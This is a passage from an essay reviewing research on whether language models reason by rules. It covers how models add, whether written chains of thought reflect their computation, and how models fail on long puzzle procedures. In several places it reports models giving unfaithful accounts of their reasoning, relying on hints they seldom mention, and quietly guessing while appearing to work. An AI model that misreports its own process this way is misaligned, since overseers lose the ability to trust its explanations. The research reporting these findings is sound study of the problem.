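They also asked whether the model builds "scientist as subject" out of two reusable parts or stores it as one unit. They fitted the formula without some of the pairings, so the fitting data might include "scientist" only in other roles, and then tested it on the missing ones. If the model stored each pairing as a separate unit, the formula could match the unfamiliar words to their roles only by chance. With three unfamiliar pairings, it would be right one time in 3! = 6. For GPT-OSS, once several pairings were unfamiliar, the formula did much better than chance on every task except arithmetic. This is good evidence that, outside arithmetic, the model combines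 fillers and roles systematically.

The researchers withheld the pairings only from the formula. The pairings probably appeared often in the language model's training data, so the result doesn't show that the model can handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often handle new pairings badly. In an earlier study they cite, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object.

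These findings bear on Fodor and Pylyshyn's old challenge to explain systematic thought using neural networks that don't simply implement a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, Smolensky's name for the intermediate view that networks come close to symbol systems without exactly implementing them. The average success rate of 90.3 per cent fits this view, although some failures may come from the researchers' method rather than the network.

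### From structure to rules

McCoy and colleagues studied the structure of representations, but they leave open how the network produces that structure and what later layers do with it. One of their syllogisms has the premises "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", which imply that no gamblers are polite agents. A model could represent each group's place in each premise exactly and still choose the conclusion because it resembles the conclusions of similar arguments in its training text. GPT-OSS got 76 per cent of the syllogisms right, so it was not applying valid rules without error.

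The edits are stronger evidence because they changed the output in the way that the rules of grammar or arithmetic require. This is hard to explain if the model only associates words with other words. But the model might have learned many narrow regularities about words in particular positions, which together give the same outputs as a general rule on these tasks. Of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions for inference, there is therefore good evidence for structured representations, but weaker evidence that a general rule drives the steps between them.

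### How models add

Addition is a good place to look for symbolic steps because everyone knows the rule. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude adds 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the answer at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. This explanation was not faithful, meaning that it did not describe the process that produced the answer.

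The answer can be exact even when the estimate isn't, because if the last digit is correct, any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum picks out the right number. On the broad definition, only the reliability of the answers matters. On the narrow definition, the verdict is unclear because it depends on what counts as a step. If the whole sum is one step, Claude applied the rule of addition correctly in this case, but if each path is a step, one of them was only approximate.

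*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a related method in three mid-sized language models. The models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A number's position along the spring's length reflects its size, and its position around the coil reflects its place in a repeating cycle. The models add two numbers by combining their helices, using what the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm.

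On a cycle of ten, for example, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6 is 216 degrees and 9 is 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, and 180 degrees stands for 5, the last digit of 15. This is an unusual way to add, but it works for any two digits. Interventions on the models' internal numbers supported this account. A network that adds like this comes closer to following a rule than one that remembers separate sums, though it operates on angles rather than written digits.

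Other models use a method that fails on some sums. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models which write an answer from left to right look only one digit ahead to decide whether to carry. This usually works for adding two numbers, but not always. For example, 351 + 246 is 597, while 357 + 246 is 603. The numbers being added have the same hundreds and tens digits in both cases, so a model that looks no further than the tens can't determine whether the answer starts with 5 or 6.

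With two numbers, this problem arises only when the tens digits add up to 9, which happens in about a tenth of random sums. With four numbers, the units column can carry anything from 0 to 3, so the first digit is uncertain whenever the total of the tens digits ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens about three-tenths of the time. As expected, Baeumel and colleagues found that the method breaks down when adding more than two numbers. A model that wrote out its working column by column from the right would avoid this problem.

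### What symbolic theories are still needed for

Griffiths and colleagues argue that even if a network can add without the school method, theories about symbols and rules are still needed, but for a more limited purpose. Psychologists used to infer that human thought is symbolic from people's ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce an endless variety of new sentences, and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do much of this too. About 67 per cent of the sentences written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared. Later models have written a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes.

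Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities no longer show that human minds work by manipulating symbols. For the same reason, the abilities can't show that language models work that way.

Symbolic theories remain useful at Marr's computational level. Arithmetic specifies what the sum of 36 and 59 should be, whatever method a system uses to find it. To explain why Claude writes 95, we have to say that it approximates addition and also describe its two paths. Griffiths and colleagues add that networks have shown these abilities only after training on material that symbolic systems produced, such as language, computer code and mathematics.

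At the algorithmic level, they call for new kinds of evidence, including a better understanding of how networks might implement symbolic systems. R. Thomas McCoy, one of them, helped provide some of that evidence in a study with colleagues a year later. Applying the narrow definition requires this kind of evidence because a network could produce a long record of correct sums by carrying digits, using a helix or combining a pair of rough paths.

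## Whether the written chain of thought is the reasoning

When a reasoning model solves a problem, it also writes a text that looks much like reasoning under the narrow definition, with statements that seem to follow from one another and lead to the answer. If the text accurately recorded how the model reached its answer, we could read it to find out whether the model follows rules. Three separate claims about this text are easily confused: that writing it improves the answers, that the answers depend on what it says, and that it faithfully describes how the model reached them.

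Hardly anyone disputes that writing out a chain of thought improves models' answers. But a text can affect an answer without explaining it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an analogy in which you solve a problem on a whiteboard, but lose your memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. You would write down intermediate results because you couldn't remember them. But you might do several calculations in your head before writing a word, and you might use a private code. Someone reading the board could therefore misunderstand how you solved the problem, even though you couldn't have solved it without the board.

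Their other example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from multiplying and adding the earlier ones, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The program needs the list so far to get the next number, but we can't tell from the list what calculation the program does. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would be just as accurate, though its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15.

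Models sometimes give unfaithful accounts of their reasoning. Claude described carrying the 1 when it had added two numbers in a different way. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites tests in which models relied on a hint in the question but often mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. People also misreport their own thinking, as a later section explains, so an unfaithful account doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning. But we can't take the text as evidence of the process without checking.

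### Training on irrelevant steps

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) in Kambhampati's group tested whether the steps need to make sense at all. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of a run of A\*, and a correct path. A\* is a standard algorithm that explores squares in order of the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Because A\* has exact rules, a program can check every line of a trace, which nobody can do for pages of ordinary English.

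The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and paths, but shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with another maze's trace. On new mazes without loops, models trained on paths alone solved 10 per cent, those trained on correct traces 79.9 per cent, and those trained on swapped traces 83.3 per cent. On mazes with randomly scattered walls, models trained on swapped traces solved 89.1 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for those trained on correct traces.

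The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, even when they found the right path. When the models trained on correct traces solved a maze, their trace was still invalid 2 per cent of the time for mazes without loops and 19 per cent of the time for mazes with scattered walls. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths then raised accuracy on the scattered-wall mazes from 56 to 89 per cent, while the share of valid traces fell from 81 to 43 per cent. On the mazes without loops, nearly all the traces stayed valid.

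Training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces gave worse results than training on either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the traces need to be consistent but don't have to be correct. They found much the same when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a language model already trained on ordinary text.

So a trace can help even if it isn't about the problem, but a model trained on correct traces may still use their content. A model trained on swapped traces must work out its path from the maze itself, because its trace describes the search of an unrelated maze. It writes the path one move at a time, so it gets a new forward pass for each move. The experiment shows that a network can solve mazes of this size without a written search of them, but it provides little evidence about problems too long to solve this way.

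### Answers without written steps

A model can even benefit from extra tokens that mean nothing. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots did not help their models, but Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that small transformers can learn to use dots in place of written steps. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, this worked only when the models were trained on worked examples whose steps could be done in parallel.

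Recent large models can use such filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answer questions without writing out any working. The models answered either straight after the question or after filler, such as dots or a count from 1 upwards.

| Question | Model | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
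| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| The last letter of the capital of Haryana | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| A chain of equations, each using the result of the last | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |

They then looked inside the networks with a method called the logit lens, which translates the numbers at any layer into the token they make most likely. For a question like the one about tungsten and carbon, the first atomic number (74) tended to appear at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum, 80, appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got such a question wrong, it had usually retrieved both numbers but not added them.

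To check whether the model used what was stored at the dots, the researchers copied the internal numbers at those positions from one question into a second question about a different fact. In questions like the one about Mozart, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second. The model gave the first question's answer 13 per cent of the time. The dots therefore held information that affected the model's answer, but nobody could have learned that information by reading them.

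In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt measured how many steps models can take in this way. One question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model has to work out that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, but must write only the final answer. With filler, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of such two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step ones. GPT-4, a much older model, answered 9.7 and 3.9 per cent. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

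The Gemini scores may be too high, because users can't switch off that model's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly. The limit also depends on the material. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 answered more than 75 per cent of four-step questions when the prompt repeated the problem and included tables of all the facts needed. It only had to match entries in the tables, not recall facts.

### Measuring the effect of each step

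If models can do several steps silently, some of what they write may be unnecessary. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley tried to measure how much. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, stop a model after each step of its chain of thought and ask for the final answer. They record the probability it gives to the answer it reached with the full chain, then slightly alter the numbers in the step and see how far this probability moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes:

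score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two drops, 0.02 and 0.20, which is 0.11. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 per cent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps barely affected its accuracy.

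I don't think these figures show that the models could have reached their answers without the decorative steps. In Wei and colleagues' cafeteria problem, the steps are 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Once the model has written the 9, we can delete the first step and it will still answer 9, although it may have needed the 3 to calculate the 9. The score can also miss this dependence early in a long problem, when the model may give the final answer a low probability whether or not someone alters the step. A step that all the later ones rely on can therefore score close to zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal pathway.

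A better test is whether a model can still solve problems without writing those steps. Zhao and colleagues trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own chains with half the steps removed. Its average chain on MATH then fell from 732 to 488 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent, so about a third of the text was unnecessary for that model.

Some of the surplus text in a chain of thought comes after the model has settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often switch from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. Ending the chain at that point shortened it by up to 55 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

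How early a model's answer can be detected depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with probes, small programs trained to predict a model's answer from its internal numbers. On easy questions from MMLU, a test that relies largely on recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the text revealed it, and stopping early saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, whose harder questions take several steps, stopping early saved up to 30 per cent. The paper describes the reasoning on these harder questions as genuine.

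### Problems that need the written steps

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern by planting errors. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved, altered one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time on GSM8K's school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on MMLU and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. The model normally scores 86.5 per cent on GSM8K and 57.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard.

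The kinds of error differed between these tests, so Jia and Mu also planted the same kind of error in easy and hard problems. Altered numbers were about 16 times as likely to spoil the answer in the multistep arithmetic of BIG-Bench Hard as in GSM8K. The low figure for easy problems is harder to interpret. The model's answer may not depend on its written steps, or the model may check the altered step against the question and find the mistake, as a careful person would.

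Simple calculations show more directly what the written values do. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) uses problems of the form "b = 2 + 3, a = 1 + b, what is a?" Qwen2.5-7B got 69 per cent right when it had to answer immediately, but when it wrote out the working, the working was perfect 99.8 per cent of the time. The tests found no sign that it had worked out b before it began to write, though they could not rule this out.

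*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that changing an intermediate value in the text changes the answer, much as changing a variable changes what a program does next. Removing the words around the values did not hurt performance. This fits Levy and colleagues' view of the text as a store of results. Changing values also gives us a way to detect a private code. If someone changes a written 5 to a 7 and the answer becomes what 7 would give, the model is using the numbers with their ordinary meaning.

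Brauer and colleagues found something similar in DeepSeek V3. When it wrote out its working for the chain of equations, each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it. With dots in place of the working, the values appeared in the same order as when the model answered in a single pass, but spread over more positions. Writing out the steps therefore changed how the model organised the computation, as well as giving it more positions to use.

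On long enough problems, such as following the shuffled cups through many moves, one forward pass is not deep enough, so the model has to do part of the computation in the text it writes. He and colleagues also proved that if a model scores above what circuits of fixed depth can achieve on such tasks, then no computation of fixed depth can produce chains like the model's own, even approximately. The tokens must therefore build on one another, and the model can't have found the answer in one pass and written the steps afterward.

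Their proof doesn't require the text to be readable or faithful. The researchers also found that, on competition problems, shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not hurt performance, while shuffling its individual tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain. The finished chain already contained the results, so the model only had to find the answer among them. Altering a finished chain can therefore show what the model needs to read at the end, which may be much less than it needed while writing.

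### The dispute over calling the text thought

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop describing a model's chain of thought as thinking. The position paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, accepts that the tokens improve answers. It argues that they need not mean the same thing to the model as to a reader, and that any match may be an accident of training on text written by people.

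Besides the maze experiments, they cite their work fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, where training on incorrect steps with correct answers gave better results than training on correct steps. In another of their studies, DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought were the most useful for training a smaller model, but people rated them the hardest to follow. They also worry about misplaced trust, because people who saw a chain of thought or a summary of it became more likely to accept wrong answers.

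They object in particular to the "aha" that DeepSeek reported in R1-Zero's text. A person who says "aha" has had a sudden change of mind, but a model, they argue, has no such internal state to change, and its next pass differs only by one more token in its input. Boppana and colleagues found evidence against this. In the models they studied, such turning points occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed a large shift in the answer the model favoured, though this does not prove that the model had an insight.

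Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that the model has learned to write useful additions to its own prompt. For a task T, there may be some text A such that

P(the model solves T after reading T and A) > P(the model solves T after reading T alone)

and A need not make sense to anyone. Kambhampati compares this to mumbling words to jog your memory. The proposal suits the swapped traces well. However, a correct half-finished solution also satisfies the inequality, so the proposal doesn't compete with the view that the text is working.

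Bubeck disagrees and says OpenAI's model reasoned as a person would when it disproved Erdős's conjecture. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the model had used a proof checker, he replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". He invited readers to look at the chain of thought, but OpenAI published only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Even the original text would show only that the steps resemble a person's, and the maze experiments showed that we can't rely on such a resemblance.

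Kambhampati's case also has a weak point, because working step by step is sometimes easier than guessing correctly. He told Quanta that he doubts a model would really work step by step before answering, because "that's a much harder task than just guessing the solution". This may be true of a question about a well-known fact. But with a long list of moves, each written step is easy, and a guess at the final order of the cups is almost always wrong. Training a model to get such problems right therefore encourages it to use its written steps.

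Neither side can yet test its view on the strongest models. The researchers who spoke to Quanta all accepted that negative results, especially from small open models, may not carry over to the newest ones. The maze experiments required training models from scratch on altered data, which outsiders can't do with a frontier model, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. Larger models might depend either more or less on their written steps. Those in Zhao and colleagues' study generally wrote fewer decorative steps, but newer models can also do more without writing anything. The theorems of He and colleagues hold for transformers of any size, so they carry over to the newest models more safely than the percentages do.

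### If the text is not the process

On the broad definition, it makes no difference whether the text describes the process. The maze model with swapped traces wrote nonsense but was the better reasoner, judged by its answers to unfamiliar problems. After training on mazes with scattered walls, it solved 95.4 per cent of cave-like mazes, a kind absent from its training, against 62.1 per cent for the model with correct traces.

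On the narrow definition, an invalid trace shows that the written steps are not the reasoning, but leaves open whether the network reasons internally. DeepSeek V3 seems to take internal steps when it finds two atomic numbers and then their sum, since the values appear in order and affect the answer. This doesn't show that the model adds by an exact rule, and it often failed to add numbers it had already found. The maze model may have learned a search procedure that no one has identified, or it may rely on many regularities in what paths tend to look like, in which case there would be no symbolic steps anywhere.

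Where the answer does depend on the text, the written statements are better candidates for the beliefs in Lawrence and Maasch's definition. The text still leaves out the rule that leads from one statement to the next, which is inside the network, just as the list of Catalan numbers leaves out the multiplication. Two models could write the same correct working, one by applying a rule and the other by recalling what usually comes next. To tell them apart without looking inside, we can make the procedure longer or less familiar and see whether each model still follows it.

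## How well models carry out a procedure they are given

If reasoning is the exact application of rules, we can test a model by giving it a long procedure with known rules and checking every step. The best-known test of this kind, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), found that reasoning models solve small versions of four simple puzzles but fail completely on larger ones. Critics soon objected, and the revised version of the paper answers their main points.

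### Apple's four puzzles

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers change sides along a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
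| Blocks world | Rearrange stacks of n blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

Each puzzle gets longer as n grows, but its rules stay the same, and a program can check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, we solve n disks by moving the top n − 1 out of the way, moving the largest disk, then moving the n − 1 onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

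Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and the "thinking" version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with their ordinary counterparts. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles, both kinds scored zero. Claude's reasoning version almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but its accuracy collapsed at about eight.

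As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left, which surprised Shojaee and colleagues. For the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping, the researchers also tried including an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt. They expected this to help, because following a method should take less work than finding one, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

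The algorithm supplied for checker jumping, however, is a search that tries each possible move and backs up at dead ends, so carrying it out by hand could take far more steps than the solution has moves. The Tower of Hanoi result is stronger evidence because that algorithm never has to back up.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments had measured the wrong thing. One objection is that some solutions are too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. Models also sometimes stop on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

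In reply, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the models fail long before they reach their token limit. The 255 moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. The first wrong move typically comes around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. If a model had merely stopped early, the moves it did list would be correct.

Other researchers tested the objection by asking models for fewer moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves per request, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek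 V3.1 make one move at a time, with software showing them the new position after each. Both models began to fail on smaller puzzles than they did when writing out the whole solution, and they often kept returning to earlier positions. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, but together the two studies make it unlikely that output limits caused the failure at eight disks.

Lawsen's objection to the river-crossing puzzle was correct. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across, so the original paper had marked models wrong on puzzles that have no solution. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say their conclusion stands because most models already failed with three pairs, typically by the fourth of 11 moves.

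Dellibarda Varela and colleagues soon found, however, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs in a boat for two. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs in a boat for four. These are easy because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and the same steps can be repeated until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Gemini did worst with five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Gemini could therefore repeat a simple routine for nearly 200 moves but could not reliably complete the 255 moves for eight disks, so the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty.

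### What compounding errors explain

Even a model with the right method will make some mistakes in carrying it out, and one wrong move makes the solution wrong. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a solution of T moves is correct with probability pᵀ. Lawsen applies this formula to tokens, but it works equally well for moves.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 12 disks (4,095 moves) |
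|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

A model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right would solve nearly every five-disk puzzle, about a third of ten-disk puzzles and almost no twelve-disk ones. A steep fall in success therefore doesn't show that the model failed to grasp the rule.

Compounding errors would also explain why giving models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Many textbooks describe the method, so the models had probably learned it already, and supplying it again would not make them carry it out more accurately.

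The first error comes early, which is a good answer to the objection about output limits but not to this one. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, half of all long attempts will go wrong by move 69, whether the full solution has 255 moves or 4,095.

But a constant error rate does not fit all of Apple's results. To solve about 94 per cent of five-disk puzzles, a model needs to get 99.8 per cent of its moves right. At that rate it would also solve about 60 per cent of eight-disk puzzles, but Claude's accuracy collapsed at that size. Claude also got past move 100 without an error with ten disks, but sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12. Each move must have become less reliable as the number of disks increased. The rule is the same for any number of disks, so this decline counts against the claim that Claude was applying it exactly apart from random slips.

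Compounding can't explain an error by the fourth move of a river crossing either. The models had to find a solution to that puzzle as well as carry it out, and they probably failed to find one. Compounding also doesn't explain why they wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a wrong token produced by unlucky sampling need not mean that the network has the wrong rule. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether sampling caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so that it always wrote the most likely token. Its accuracy then collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2 per cent of puzzles with normal sampling. In these failures, the most likely token was wrong at some point.

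### Errors that keep coming back

The formula pᵀ assumes that mistakes are scattered at random. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this assumption in *LEAD*. They put the best strategy for each puzzle in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. In one condition, they asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt that showed only the current position. This generally worked better than asking for the whole solution. Su and colleagues, by contrast, kept the full history of moves in the prompt.

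On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each step wrong at most 8 per cent of the time. Taking a majority vote over three answers reduces an 8 per cent error rate to about 2 per cent, even if all the wrong answers agree. Pushkin and Abbé cite work by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, who used a form of voting to complete a million-step task without error.

In checker jumping, by contrast, the models got most steps right nearly every time but a few steps wrong more than half the time. Voting increases the error rate on such steps, for example from 60 per cent to about 65 per cent with three votes. The difficult steps also differed from model to model. Pushkin and Abbé found that when o4-mini made a mistake, it had usually chosen the right move but written down the new position incorrectly. It tended to leave out a checker from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2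 tended to add one.

On Broome's account of rule-following, the correct answer by a person's own rule is the one they would give most often if they repeated the task. By that standard, o4-mini's errors with the disks are slips, because its most common answer is right, but on the hardest checker steps its most common answer is wrong, so we can't say that it follows the rule there and occasionally fails.

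A model's accuracy on a difficult step can depend on where it starts. In a puzzle with 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 got one step right only half the time when it started from that step, but every time when it started two moves earlier and worked forward.

Pushkin and Abbé used this in their method. When several answers for a step disagreed, the method prompted the model to predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, then counted votes across the overlapping predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved 76 per cent of puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 solved 80 per cent of puzzles with 17 on each side, which take 323 moves. The models used no outside tools to work out the moves, but a separate program controlled when to prompt them again and which answer to accept.

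### Giving up on the procedure

A model that writes less as a problem gets longer may have stopped following the procedure altogether. In *RELIC* (2026), Petty, Hu and colleagues found evidence of this by giving models an invented grammar and a string, and asking whether the grammar generates the string. In a small grammar, for example, S might become A B, A become C D, B become E F, and C, D, E and F become the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72 respectively. This grammar generates "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72".

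Petty and colleagues generated the grammars and strings at random, so the models had almost certainly never seen them. The grammars had up to 500 rules and the strings up to 50 symbols. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 70.4 per cent overall, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Every model fell to near chance on the largest grammars.

The standard algorithm for this task takes time proportional to the cube of the string's length, so a string of 50 symbols needs 1,000 times as much work as one of 5. The models' output instead peaked on fairly short strings, at about a tenth of the token limit, and then fell. To find out why, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models. These models often tried to derive short strings from the rules, but as the strings got longer they increasingly guessed from irrelevant features, such as the string's length, a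 shift the researchers call "quiet quitting". OpenAI hides o3's chain of thought, but o3's token use followed the same curve, so Petty and colleagues infer that it also began to guess.

Guessing an answer from the length of a string is stronger evidence that a model isn't reasoning under the narrow definition than an occasional mistake is, because a model that goes wrong at move 100 may still have been applying the rule. Guessing also makes competence harder to judge, since we can't tell how far the model could have followed the rules if it had kept going.

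Petty and colleagues published their study in July 2026 but tested the models in April and May 2025, so their results describe an older generation. GPT-5 seems to have the same problem of giving up early, but only on some puzzles. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on five instances of various logic puzzles at each level of difficulty. On Galaxies, its average output fell from about 21,000 tokens at the easy level to about 5,400 at the hard level, where it solved none. On Keen, it wrote about 40,000 tokens at the hard level, nearly three times as many as at the level below, and also solved none.

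### Newer models

Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro shows a different pattern. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave the model large blocks-world problems with the rules for moving blocks and one solved example, but no method. Suppose the goal is to put block 3 on block 16, and 7 blocks are stacked on block 3 and another 3 blocks on block 16. Removing each of these 10 blocks takes two actions (lifting it and putting it down), and moving block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions.

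When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 tokens of thinking for each action in the shortest plan, or about 1,000 for this one. The ratio stayed the same as plans grew longer, and many of the failures came near the upper end of its token use. It found the shortest possible plan for some problems with over 100 target blocks. When Bohnet and colleagues disguised the blocks as points in an abstract network, Gemini still solved large problems, though it began to fail at smaller sizes.

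We would expect a model that works through the problem step by step to use a constant number of tokens per action, although we can't tell from the count alone what rule it used. Gemini solved about 58 per cent of the problems in this series, and the paper reports only 21 per cent as solved in the fewest possible actions, which seems inconsistent with its claim of "near-perfect precision".

Results are similar for simpler procedures. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could follow chains of stated equivalences (A is equivalent to B, B to C, and so on). GPT-5-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 were wrong about 1 per cent of the time even on problems of size 144. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models as recent as GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, still describes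 performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapsing sharply once solutions become too long for a model to keep track of the disks.

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and blamed a quirk in how developers had trained an older generation of models. He said the problem does not affect OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards. He gave no figures, but said it would be interesting to revisit the results. The puzzle studies above don't test his claim, because the newest OpenAI model they include is GPT-5.2. Given how much models improved between 2025 and 2026, it is plausible that the newest ones can solve puzzles of the sizes Apple used.

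Kambhampati would not be surprised if they did. In his view, Apple's researchers had exposed the models' "inference horizon", the number of steps their training equips them to follow. He thinks newer models can follow more steps, but that in most cases they probably haven't learned the algorithm.

A system can follow a rule exactly and still have a size limit. A pocket calculator with eight digits can't add two 20-digit numbers, but it applies the rule of addition exactly to numbers that fit. The way a model fails is more informative than the size at which it fails. A model that follows a rule exactly should make no errors until it runs out of tokens or memory, and should use more tokens as the problem gets longer. Gemini 3 Pro comes closer to this than the models in RELIC did, but it also begins to fail intermittently well before it fails every time.

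### Whether writing a program counts

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing its 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. One of the models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had collapsed at eight disks in Apple's test. Pushkin and Abbé take this to suggest that the models understand the method and fail only in carrying it out.

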